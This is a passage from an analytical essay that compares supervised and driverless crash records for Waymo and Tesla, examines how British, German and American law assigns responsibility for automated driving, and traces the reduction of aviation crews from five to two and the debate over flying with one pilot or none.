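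Waymo's supervised record was a much weaker guide. The 2020 exercise found no severe injuries, real or simulated, in 6.1 million miles, and serious crashes did turn out to be rare after the drivers left. But by the 3/*n* formula, that result was compatible with a rate as high as one per 2 million miles, five times the rate for human drivers in Phoenix, who have about one serious crash per 10 million miles. An average human driver would probably have had none in 6.1 million miles either, so the record could not show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

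### Tesla's two records

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, has driven far more miles. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives Tesla's count for the United States and Canada as 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million. This rate is very close to the invented one at the start of the section. Tesla also counts crashes in which the driver or the system switched FSD off shortly before impact, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Otherwise, Tesla could leave out crashes in which the driver noticed the danger too late.

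Tesla's comparisons with other drivers are less convincing. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, calls the company's safety report "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis", partly because the average American car in the comparison is so old. Tesla also estimated rather than measured the national rate of minor collisions, using the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars.

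NHTSA collects reports of crashes that involve driver assistance, but the reports don't include the number of miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 such Tesla crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Crashes should increase as more people use the system. The critic's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) argues that they have grown faster than miles. It counts 950 crashes with airbag deployments between January and September, well over twice as many as a year earlier. It also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 percent, so harder roads may explain part of the increase.

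Tesla's robotaxis, which use a modified version of FSD, began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with human monitors on board. Tesla started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Fortune (2026) cites Electrek's estimate that the early service had one crash per 57,000 miles. The estimate divides about 800,000 miles by the 14 crashes in Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Most of the crashes were minor. EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) warns that the mileage was extrapolated and that nobody outside Tesla could tell who was at fault, because the company had withheld its descriptions of the crashes.

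Motorhead counted 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to the end of September 2026, or about one per 83,000 miles. The cars therefore seem to have crashed no more often after the monitors left, though with so few crashes the apparent improvement could be chance. Crashes per mile probably fell over time, although Motorhead sees a decline in safety because crashes rose from three a month to nine in August and six in September. Mileage was growing quickly, from 380,000 in July to a million by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026).

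These totals consist mostly of low-speed bumps, which a monitor could do little to prevent. EVwire reports that the 17 incidents up to March happened at an average of 5.9 miles per hour, and that other drivers caused many of them. So it isn't surprising that removing the monitors made little difference to the total, and we can infer little about serious crashes from it.

According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), Tesla's first driverless safety report covered 3.1 million miles up to October 18 and listed no airbag deployments and no injuries. The claim about injuries is doubtful. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September report to NHTSA in which a passenger reported seeking medical care after a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour.

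If the airbag count is right, the robotaxis have had no major collisions. That would be very unlikely under the more pessimistic forecasts from Tesla's supervised record, which shows one major collision per 5.3 million miles. If the supervising drivers missed 1 percent of dangerous errors, the unsupervised rate would be one per 53,000 miles, and the robotaxis should have had about 58 major collisions. If the drivers missed 10 percent, the robotaxis should have had about six. For the two records to be consistent, FSD's drivers would have to miss at least a fifth of the errors that lead to major collisions.

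That is possible, and the Gothenburg result of 28 percent would fit. But the robotaxis run different software from customers' cars and drive in different places, and the supervised total includes collisions that no driver could have prevented. Any of these differences could make the robotaxis look better than the calculation predicts, even if customers are good supervisors.

Remote operators also drive the robotaxis at times. Motorhead found five crashes while a remote operator was steering, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, included no crashes with a remote operator steering. Tesla's driverless record therefore includes some help from people, and an outsider can't tell how much without knowing how often the operators take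 over.

Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that in October the regulator began assessing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. It listed no crashes. The newest mileage figure doesn't help much either, because Tesla didn't make clear whether it included supervised miles when announcing it on December 2, as Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

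Supervised driving can also be harder than the service it is meant to predict. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals in normal service, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The two with reported injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver, while the four in driverless service happened at about 5 miles per hour or less. A forecast based on those trials would have overestimated injuries in the driverless service.

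Neither company's supervised crash record strictly predicted its driverless record. Waymo estimated the crashes its human drivers had prevented, but had too few miles to forecast serious ones. Tesla's billions of supervised miles couldn't establish whether its driverless cars would be much safer or much more dangerous than a human driver, and only the driverless miles have begun to narrow that range. These results count against treating a long supervised record as proof of driverless safety. People who see the levels as separate designs would expect safety to deteriorate sharply when the humans left, but neither fleet became obviously more dangerous. However, both companies chose when and where to remove the humans, and would presumably have kept them in the cars if the early results had been bad.

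## Whether responsibility passes by degrees

When Tesla removed the human monitors from its robotaxis, it removed the people a court could most easily have blamed for a crash. The law can reduce such a person's responsibility gradually as the machine does more of the driving, or end it all at once.

### Britain's self-driving test

Britain has chosen to have responsibility pass all at once. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The wording doesn't specify where that individual is, so the car would seem to be disqualified if an employee watched through a camera, ready to brake.

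The government applies the test to particular places and circumstances. A car could pass it for motorways in dry weather and fail it for village streets. Each approved feature must also work in one of two modes. A "no-user-in-charge" feature can drive an empty car, and a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems on the journey. A "user-in-charge" feature needs someone in the car who could take control. In both modes, a company must take general responsibility for keeping the car up to the test's standard.

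Part 2 of the Act gives the user-in-charge an immunity, so she commits no offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself. In other respects she is still the driver. The immunity doesn't cover her own condition, such as being drunk, nor does it cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car badly parked. She also loses it if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself somewhere it shouldn't.

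If the car prompts her to take over, her immunity ends when the time allowed for this, the "transition period", runs out. Suppose the period is ten seconds. She is immune if the car runs a red light after nine seconds, but can be guilty if it does so after eleven, even though she hasn't touched the wheel. Her legal duty returns all at once, although her awareness of the road would come back gradually over those seconds.

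The Act softens this in two ways. If the car fails to meet a requirement to cope safely with a user who doesn't respond, she keeps her immunity for the result. And if she takes over just as the car's earlier mistake is about to cause a crash, she is guilty only if she then drives worse than a careful and competent driver would have in her position.

### Why the Law Commissions wanted a line

The Act grew out of *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The commissions accepted that, in technical terms, "there is a continuum between the different levels of automation", and that a very good assistance feature may look much like a self-driving one. But they called the legal difference "profound" because "humans either pay attention or they do not". Once the law allows someone to stop watching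 the road, it can't fairly punish her for failing to notice something on it.

This argument is too simple as psychology. The experiments on supervision suggest that attention fades gradually, and some of the Gothenburg drivers hit an object while looking straight at it. The argument is better if it is about permission instead of attention. A driver is either allowed to watch a film or not, and neither she nor a court could use an instruction to pay 40 percent attention.

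The Law Commissions also had a commercial reason for a firm line. They wanted to give manufacturers a goal to aim for, with a clear advantage for making a car that is safe without human monitoring. This is a sensible reason to have a line, but it isn't evidence about whether the machines on either side of it are different.

The Law Commissions didn't tie the threshold for calling a car self-driving to the SAE levels, because those levels describe what a designer intends, whereas a regulator has to check what a car can do. They also found the division between Levels 3 and 4 "far from clear cut", because a car at either level may stop in its own lane. A substantial minority of the people they consulted wanted to call a car self-driving only if it could move out of traffic when its user failed to respond. The Law Commissions thought this was too strict, since some British motorways have no hard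 shoulder and a human driver couldn't do it there either. They expected the car, at a minimum, to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

The British line therefore differs from the one that mattered most to the engineers. A car with a user-in-charge has crossed the British line but may still need a human as its fallback, so it isn't in unsupervised operation. It has to cross a second line, into the no-user-in-charge mode, before the person can leave. Britain has three legal positions, including ordinary supervised driving, and a company could move through them one at a time.

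### A line nobody has crossed

No car has yet passed the test, because the government can't approve any until Parliament accepts a statement of safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in June that a consultation on the draft would run until September and the final version would follow in 2027. Until then, nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge or have the immunity.

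One part of the Act is already in force. Since May 15, 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers with or without a driver. In London, the government issues the permit, but Transport for London must consent, as the London Assembly Transport Committee notes in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the process by early September.

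Uber and the British company Wayve used an older legal route for their London service. They registered the cars as private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver has to sit at the wheel, stay ready to intervene and answer for the whole journey. Popa calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical". That slightly overstates the case, because nobody has shown that the cars would be safe without a driver. But if the companies got a permit, the driver's responsibility could end immediately, even if the software stayed the same.

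### What drivers keep elsewhere

Germany also lets a driver turn away from the road, but leaves her with more duties. Under its road traffic law, as published by Haufe, whoever switches on a "highly or fully automated" function counts as the driver, even while she isn't steering. She must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, and must take over without delay if the system asks her to or if "obvious circumstances" mean that the conditions for using it no longer hold.

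The Law Commissions compared this with the French highway code and a proposal by Australia's National Transport Commission. The table shows when the person in the driving seat must act while the car is driving itself.

| Country | What she must respond to | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | A request from the car | By the end of the transition period |
| Germany | A request from the car, or obvious circumstances | Without delay |
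| France | A request from the car, police and traffic officers, or emergency vehicles | Within a set period for the car's request; immediately for the others |
| Australia (proposed) | A request from the car, mechanical failure, or emergency vehicles | Without undue delay |

Suppose heavy snow starts to fall on a car that isn't designed for it, and the car doesn't prompt the person inside to take over. If it then slides through a junction, a British user-in-charge would be immune. A German driver might not be, because bad weather came up as an example when the upper house of the German parliament considered the rule.

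The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about such duties. They suspected that the lists reflected what the machines couldn't do rather than what a distracted person could be expected to notice, and that manufacturers might use them to blame users for the machine's failures. This objection is strong when someone who is reading is expected to spot a road sign, but weaker for sirens. Most people would hear a siren, though a deaf driver or one playing loud music might not. The Law Commissions even rejected SAE International's view that a Level 3 user should deal with a burst tyre. In the United States, 612 people died in incidents involving burst tyres in 2019, and most of the drivers were presumably already watching the road.

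The German rule makes the transfer of responsibility somewhat gradual. Snow becomes obvious by degrees, and "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged case by case, according to an official evaluation published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament. A German driver therefore can't know exactly when responsibility returns to her. The British deadline is clearer, but its length is somewhat arbitrary. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping sets a minimum of ten seconds, and a review for the British government found no single accepted figure for how long people need to take back control.

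In 2021, Germany passed a separate set of rules for cars with no driver, which may operate only in approved areas. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's papers on the bill, autonomous functions are distinct because they don't provide for a driver at all. The main duties fall on the vehicle's keeper instead, though Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, doubt that a private owner could fulfil them. The law also requires "technical supervision", a role that *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, describes as a new bearer of liability.

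Unlike duty, a German keeper's liability to compensate victims does not change, either gradually or abruptly, as cars become more automated. The keeper has to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault, and the research service notes that this stays the same for automated cars. A person hit by a car can claim from its keeper whether a human was driving, supervising or absent. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car must pay the victim directly without proof of fault, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

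### Two-thirds of the fault

American courts provide the best evidence that responsibility passes by degrees, because a jury can divide fault by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend.

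In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February that the judge had refused to overturn the verdict because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation argued that the company had done nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). A business coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the appeals court to throw out the whole award, and the Chamber lists the case as pending.

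The verdict counts against the idea that a supervising driver carries all the responsibility. Canellas and Haga had predicted something like it. They argued that a designer could be liable for an accident if scientists already knew that the design tended to cause accidents of that kind. They also argued that decades of research had shown that designs relying on people to monitor machines do tend to cause such accidents. In their view, carmakers sold drivers "the fantasy of being a passenger" while treating them as fully liable.

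But the jury divided only the blame for the harm, and McGee alone had the duty to watch the road. A jury could divide fault the same way between a speeding driver and a company that sold him bad tyres, with no automation involved. One verdict can't show that responsibility passes by degrees. That would take a series of verdicts in which the manufacturer's share rose as its cars did more of the driving.

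The driver's share of the fault would also drop abruptly to zero at full autonomy. As the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) points out, a truly autonomous truck has no driver to take two-thirds of the fault, so the jury would have to assign that share to somebody else, such as the manufacturer, the operator or another road user. Legislators can also change who pays without any change in the technology. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

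### The safety operator in Tempe

Criminal courts are less able to divide blame. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was supposed to be watching the road, but prosecutors alleged that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

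The test car would still count as Level 4 under SAE International's rule, but that didn't help Vasquez, because her job was to supervise it. The British test wouldn't have helped her either, since a car isn't travelling autonomously while someone is monitoring it in order to intervene. In both cases, the person's responsibility depends on what she has to do rather than on what the car may eventually be able to do.

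The case only partly supports the idea that responsibility switches all at once. Vasquez's plea meant that no trial court ruled on how the duty was divided. She received the only criminal penalty, but that doesn't mean she was the only cause of the crash. Federal accident investigators blamed her inattention and also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators. After the crash, Uber installed equipment to detect inattentive operators, as Canellas and Haga mention, so the company evidently thought it could address the problem.

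### Where the line comes from

Courts and legislators must sometimes draw a line where there is no natural boundary, as with the age of adulthood. The lines for self-driving cars differ between countries, which suggests that they are at least partly a matter of convention. If a carmaker sold the same Level 3 car in Germany and France, its users would have to watch for different things in each country.

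The legal line can still affect the car's design. If a British user-in-charge has no duty to notice a flood, the car has to detect it and request help in time. Each duty the law takes away from the human becomes a requirement for the manufacturer or the operator. Two cars with the same original design could therefore end up with different equipment if the law gave their users different duties.

Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Tesla's safety report, has proposed classifying cars by what people have to do. He thinks the SAE levels reflect an engineer's view rather than a driver's, according to *Safe Autonomy*, a summary by PAVE, a group that promotes public education about automated vehicles. He suggested four modes. In assistive mode, a person drives with some help. In supervised mode, the car drives and the person watches it. In automated mode, the person doesn't have to watch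 but may have other duties, and in autonomous mode the car needs nobody.

Cases are difficult when a person and a computer take turns or share the work, which Koopman and the law professor William Widen have called "the awkward middle". They would hold the computer to the same duty of care as a human driver and give the person a fair chance to take over before making her responsible again. This proposal is close to the British transition period and has the same weakness, because someone has to decide how long a fair chance lasts.

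Another scheme based on roles, *Driving Automation Definitions*, divides the middle levels more usefully, by why the person might have to drive. At Level 3, she must drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety". At Level 4, she may have to drive when prompted in order to reach her destination. Sleeping through the prompt may put her in danger at Level 3 but will only make her late at Level 4. The engineering divides at the same point, because only the Level 4 car needs a full set of backups.

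## The record in aviation

Airlines already let a pilot nap in her seat while the other pilot flies, and aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting her sleep for two hours or more on long flights. Someone who believes in a continuous progression can see the proposal as the next step in a long series, because cockpit crews have already shrunk from five people to two. The descent test is whether pilotless aircraft grew out of that series, and the gaps test is whether aircraft have lasted at the stages in between.

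### From five to two

Around 1950, an airliner crossing an ocean might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Airlines dropped the last three as machines took over their work.

| Crew member | Main job | What took over | When most airlines made the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanging messages with the ground, often in Morse code | Voice radio that the pilots could use themselves | 1950s and 1960s |
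| Navigator | Working out the aircraft's position over oceans | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation, which tracks position from the aircraft's own movements | 1960s and 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Watching and adjusting the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure | Computers that monitor these systems and show the pilots any faults | 1980s onwards |

The machines also created new work for the pilots, who had to set them up and check them. In 1983 a Korean Air Lines 747 with no navigator flew for more than five hours on a compass heading while its crew apparently believed that the autopilot was following the inertial navigation system. The aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

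The flight engineer's job caused the biggest dispute. Small jets such as the DC-9 had flown with two pilots since the 1960s, but the main American pilots' union wanted a third person on larger ones. In 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size. It concluded that two pilots could safely fly a new, longer DC-9 and the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310, which were then in development, and that safety did not justify adding a third person. Boeing converted the 767s it had already begun building with a flight engineer's station. By 1989 even the 747 had a two-pilot version.

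This history supports the continuous path on the gaps test, because airlines flew for years with crews of four, and then three, before reducing the crew again. But all these aircraft had a crew supervising the automation, so the series shows only that supervised automation can need fewer supervisors.

The standard airliner crew has stayed at two pilots for more than forty years, although autopilots have improved enormously. One reason is that the navigator and the flight engineer had specific tasks, and engineers could build a machine for each, whereas the second pilot can do everything the first can. The second pilot is there partly to check the first pilot's decisions and partly to take over if the first pilot is incapacitated, so a machine replacing the second pilot would have to be able to do the whole job, even if it rarely had to.

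European rules also require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and of any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, as EASA explains in its plan for new rules on crew size. Outside airlines, one pilot may fly several kinds of business jet. Many aircraft have only one pilot, but they are small. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, note that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

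Regulators can also add a pilot back. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation jets designed for two, after a review found "widespread non-compliance" with their conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). The arrangement was 40 years old and affected roughly 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The exemptions depended on special training, so this is weak evidence about automation, but it shows that regulators can require a second pilot on the same aircraft when they lose confidence in pilots' training.

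### One pilot awake

Long flights often carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. Manufacturers have suggested that two could be enough if one flew alone during the cruise while the other slept. A more ambitious idea is to have only one pilot on board for the whole flight. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study both ideas, and they finished in June 2025.

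Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the cruise idea in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They described what two pilots do in about 25 situations, from a planned handover to a fuel leak, and asked what would change if one of them was asleep. They also used interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. In the experiments, one pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing, whereas European guidance for naps allows 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

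The first hazard is that the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated. Pilots watch each other for signs of this, but in a 1971 experiment with subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a human colleague. Cameras and eye trackers may detect drowsiness but can miss other signs, such as confused decisions. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

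Past accidents show how much the second pilot can matter. US records for the 1980s include 51 cases of incapacitation on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. According to the report on single-pilot flight by Rutten and colleagues, charter and similar flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since investigators are more likely to hear about a lone pilot's illness if he crashes. It is still hard to see how a lone pilot who lost consciousness in an aircraft of that period could have survived.

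Fatigue makes incapacitation more likely. In the A320 simulator, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The workload was comfortable, and pilots said they were bored. Bainbridge described the same problem, but here the second pilot, who might have noticed the first nodding off, is away resting.

The pilot flying might have to handle an emergency alone for up to 35 minutes after waking the second pilot, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last that long. In the experiment, crews in which one pilot had just cut short a rest dealt with an engine fire as well as other crews did. But few pilots took part, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit before the fire started. Several pilots also thought it unrealistic to expect a captain who returns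 to the cockpit during an emergency to wait a fixed period before getting involved.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave even less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. Rutten and colleagues were unsure whether a sleeping pilot could wake up, realise what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in the roughly 15 seconds available.

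The last major hazard is that nobody checks the lone pilot's decisions. In the A350 simulator, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only when the other pilot returned and they went through the options together. A computer could check predictable tasks, such as entering the right altitude, but the researchers knew of none that could check every decision. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because the pilot flying has to stay strapped in and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

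Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. EASA agreed that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", taking current cockpits as its reference. This doesn't establish that flying with one pilot would be more dangerous. Manufacturers gave the researchers few details of the systems they were developing, and a cockpit with a better system for monitoring the pilot and an automatic check on decisions might do better. But anyone who wants to remove the second pilot has to prove that flying with one is as safe.

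The researchers also expected little economic benefit, because they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. If they are right, airlines may stop at two pilots partly because reducing the crew further would gain them little.

### After the study

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that would reduce pilots' workload and monitor their alertness, and to use it first with two pilots. Only data from normal two-pilot flights could justify considering a smaller crew. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, notes that EASA had already said in January 2025 that cockpits would need to change. The journalist Thierry Dubois saw more of a reversal, and *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate* calls it "a change of heart".

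The method in EASA's plan follows the continuous path, because companies would improve a supervised product and collect evidence from it. That evidence would have the same weakness as supervised driving data. If a colleague nudges a drowsy pilot awake before the monitor reacts, nobody learns whether the monitor would have reacted in time. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording when the monitor and the colleague each detected the drowsiness.

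Some of the new software is meant to help with the checking a second pilot does. AVweb reports that one finalist in a September 2026 EASA competition helps crews compare their options and identify what they are uncertain about. The tool's maker says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". A tool like this might have caught the wrong diversion airport, but it would need testing with a tired pilot who had nobody else to ask.

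In 2022, Airbus presented its aims for flying with one pilot during cruise, which included managing drowsiness, giving the pilot more help with failures and allowing a safe toilet break. The argument about whether to pursue them continued after the study. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign to keep two pilots on every flight. The ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes the manufacturers' proposals as a continuing threat. Sara Nelson, who chairs the ITF's aviation section, said that "one pilot means no backup". The unions have jobs to protect, but the researchers also worried about backup. A single pilot would have backup if a machine could land the aircraft by itself.

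### Two to one, and one to none

Rutten and colleagues came close to saying that an aircraft must be able to fly itself before it can operate with one pilot. If the only pilot collapses, something has to choose an airport, fly there and land, so in practice the aircraft must be "capable of autonomous flight". A human on the ground might help, but the aircraft would then depend on a secure and reliable radio link. This suggests that most of the new functions must be in place when the crew goes from two to one, before anyone considers removing the last pilot.

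The reliability these functions need is another matter, and a rule from aviation medicine helps to show why. The "1 percent rule" allows an airline pilot to fly if her chance of becoming incapacitated is no more than 1 percent a year, or about one in a million per hour. Only about a tenth of a flight is critical, mainly around take-off and landing, and the rule assumes that the other pilot fails to take over in one critical case in 100. The resulting chance of a crash is

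10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

or one in a billion. With a lone pilot, incapacitation at any point in the flight is fatal unless the machine lands safely. If it fails in a fraction *q* of these cases, matching the old risk requires

10⁻⁶ × q ≤ 10⁻⁹, so q ≤ 1/1,000

The machine can therefore fail once in every 1,000 times it has to take over. With no pilot on board, it has to fly every flight, so to meet the same target of one fatal failure in a billion hours, it could fail only once in 100 million ten-hour flights. By this measure, going from one pilot to none is the larger change by a factor of 100,000.

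The calculation favors the single-pilot aircraft because it counts only complete incapacitation. Pilots in the survey noticed a colleague who was subtly incapacitated, often by fatigue, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If even one in 100 of these cases required the machine to take over, it would do so 20 times as often as in the calculation and could fail no more than once in 20,000 takeovers.

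A pilotless aircraft would also have to deal with emergencies that nobody had planned for. In 2009 birds disabled both engines of an airliner leaving New York, and the captain decided to land on the Hudson River. The automation in a single-pilot airliner would have to handle such an emergency without a pilot only if the pilot had also collapsed, which would be extremely unlikely, but in a pilotless airliner it would always have to do so. Going from two pilots to one therefore adds functions to the automation, while going from one to none requires much more reliability and judgement.

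Flying with only one pilot awake during cruise is an intermediate case. The autopilot has to keep the aircraft safe until the second pilot is ready, which might take 35 minutes, and keep working after a fault elsewhere in the aircraft. For ships with a sleeping crew, Rødseth and Wennersberg likewise proposed comparing how long the automation can manage alone with how long the crew needs to get ready. Manufacturers could approach this kind of flying gradually by lengthening the time the aircraft can manage alone, but landing without a pilot would still require additional functions.

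### Aircraft that never had a pilot

Drones developed separately from the airlines' reductions in crew size. Many early drones were targets for gunners to shoot at, so they could not safely carry a pilot. Britain's Queen Bee of 1935 was a radio-controlled biplane adapted from a training aircraft. The American Firebee, a jet-powered target from 1951, became the basis for reconnaissance drones that flew thousands of missions over Vietnam and its neighbours. The Predator, which first flew in 1994, came from another line of reconnaissance drones. The military removed the pilots because the missions were dangerous or long, well before automation could fly as well as people.

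A human on the ground controlled most of these aircraft, so they did not operate unsupervised. The Predator's pilot could be thousands of miles away, connected by satellite. If the connection failed, the drone followed a programmed route until the connection returned. Because the pilot was on the ground, designers had to give the aircraft a basic fallback, although they could rely on restricted airspace and accept losing some aircraft.

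On the descent test, this favours separate designs, since the Predator descended from target drones and not from the two-pilot airliner. But drones themselves became more autonomous gradually. Later aircraft such as the Global Hawk could take off, fly a planned route and land by themselves while an operator watched. Drones and airliners also share technology. Inertial navigation helped to replace the airliner's navigator and also lets a drone find its way without a pilot. Critics of a single scale can therefore argue that navigation and the pilot's role have separate histories.

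### Air taxis with and without a pilot

Air taxis provide a more direct comparison, because companies are building similar electric aircraft for similar short trips but have made opposite choices about whether to have a pilot on board. Most of these aircraft take off vertically. The table shows the status of four of them in late 2026.

| Aircraft | Pilot on board | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EHang EH216-S (China) | No | Certified for pilotless passenger flights, but without permission to sell tickets to the public |
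| Wisk Generation 6 (US) | No | In flight tests since December 2025 |
| Joby S4 (US) | Yes | FAA test pilots expected to begin training in the first half of 2027 |
| Archer Midnight (US) | Yes | No piloted flight yet that switches from hovering to flying on its wings |

EHang has flown passengers without a pilot more than 5,000 times in the city of Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (2026). The company has approvals for its design, production, individual aircraft and operations, but the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported in August that regulators had delayed commercial service in Hefei. EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, attributed the delay to general caution after a serious accident in June involving a piloted light aircraft, not to EHang's technology. The company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

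AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reports that both companies, which once planned to start commercial flights in 2025, now expect to carry their first paying passengers in the US in 2027. Under a US trial programme, Joby can do this before its aircraft is fully certified, but only once FAA pilots have begun the official flight tests, which typically take six to 18 months. Archer plans to use an experimental approval meant for showing an aircraft to possible customers. Its current certificate covers only runway take-offs and landings, and it must complete 50 hours of flight testing after its first piloted transition before it can request approval for vertical ones.

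A pilotless air taxi therefore got its certificates before either of these piloted ones, which is hard to explain if a company must build a supervised version first. But the comparison is uneven, because EHang has a different regulator and its two-seat aircraft makes short flights on fixed routes. Staff on the ground also monitor these flights, which may therefore not count as unsupervised.

EHang's safety record is still too short to settle that. By the 3/*n* formula, 5,000 flights without an accident show only that accidents happen no more than about once in 1,700 flights. EHang also counts almost 100,000 safe flights by all aircraft in the series, which would lower the limit to about one in 33,000. Airlines have a fatal accident less than once in a million flights.

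Air taxi companies have a stronger reason than airlines to remove the pilot. Joby's aircraft seats a pilot and four passengers, so replacing the pilot with a fifth passenger would increase paying seats by 25 percent. Removing one of the two pilots from a jet with 180 passengers would free almost no space. This may be why companies are trying to skip the single-pilot stage in air taxis, while large airliners still have two pilots.

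Joby may eventually provide a better test of whether pilotless aircraft develop from piloted ones. In 2024 it bought the autonomy division of Xwing, which had been developing pilotless flight for small cargo aircraft. If Joby sells its piloted air taxi for several years and then upgrades it to fly without a pilot, that will be a clear example of continuous progression in aviation, whereas needing a new aircraft with different flight controls would support the view that the levels are separate designs.

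### Full authority for a few minutes

Some aircraft have a pilot for ordinary flying and a machine that can take over completely in an emergency. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, got its first approval for an automatic landing system for small aircraft in 2020. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button to start the system, which can also switch itself on. It then works without supervision, which the passengers usually couldn't provide. It picks an airport based on weather, fuel and runway, uses a synthetic voice to tell controllers what it is doing, lands, and stops the engine.

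The automatic landing system was first used in a real emergency in December 2025, when a twin-engine turboprop lost cabin pressure over Colorado. According to the aircraft's operator, the system switched itself on as designed. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they faced cloud, ice and mountains, so they let the system land while they watched it. It landed successfully, but under supervision, so the flight did not test what would happen if nobody on board could intervene.

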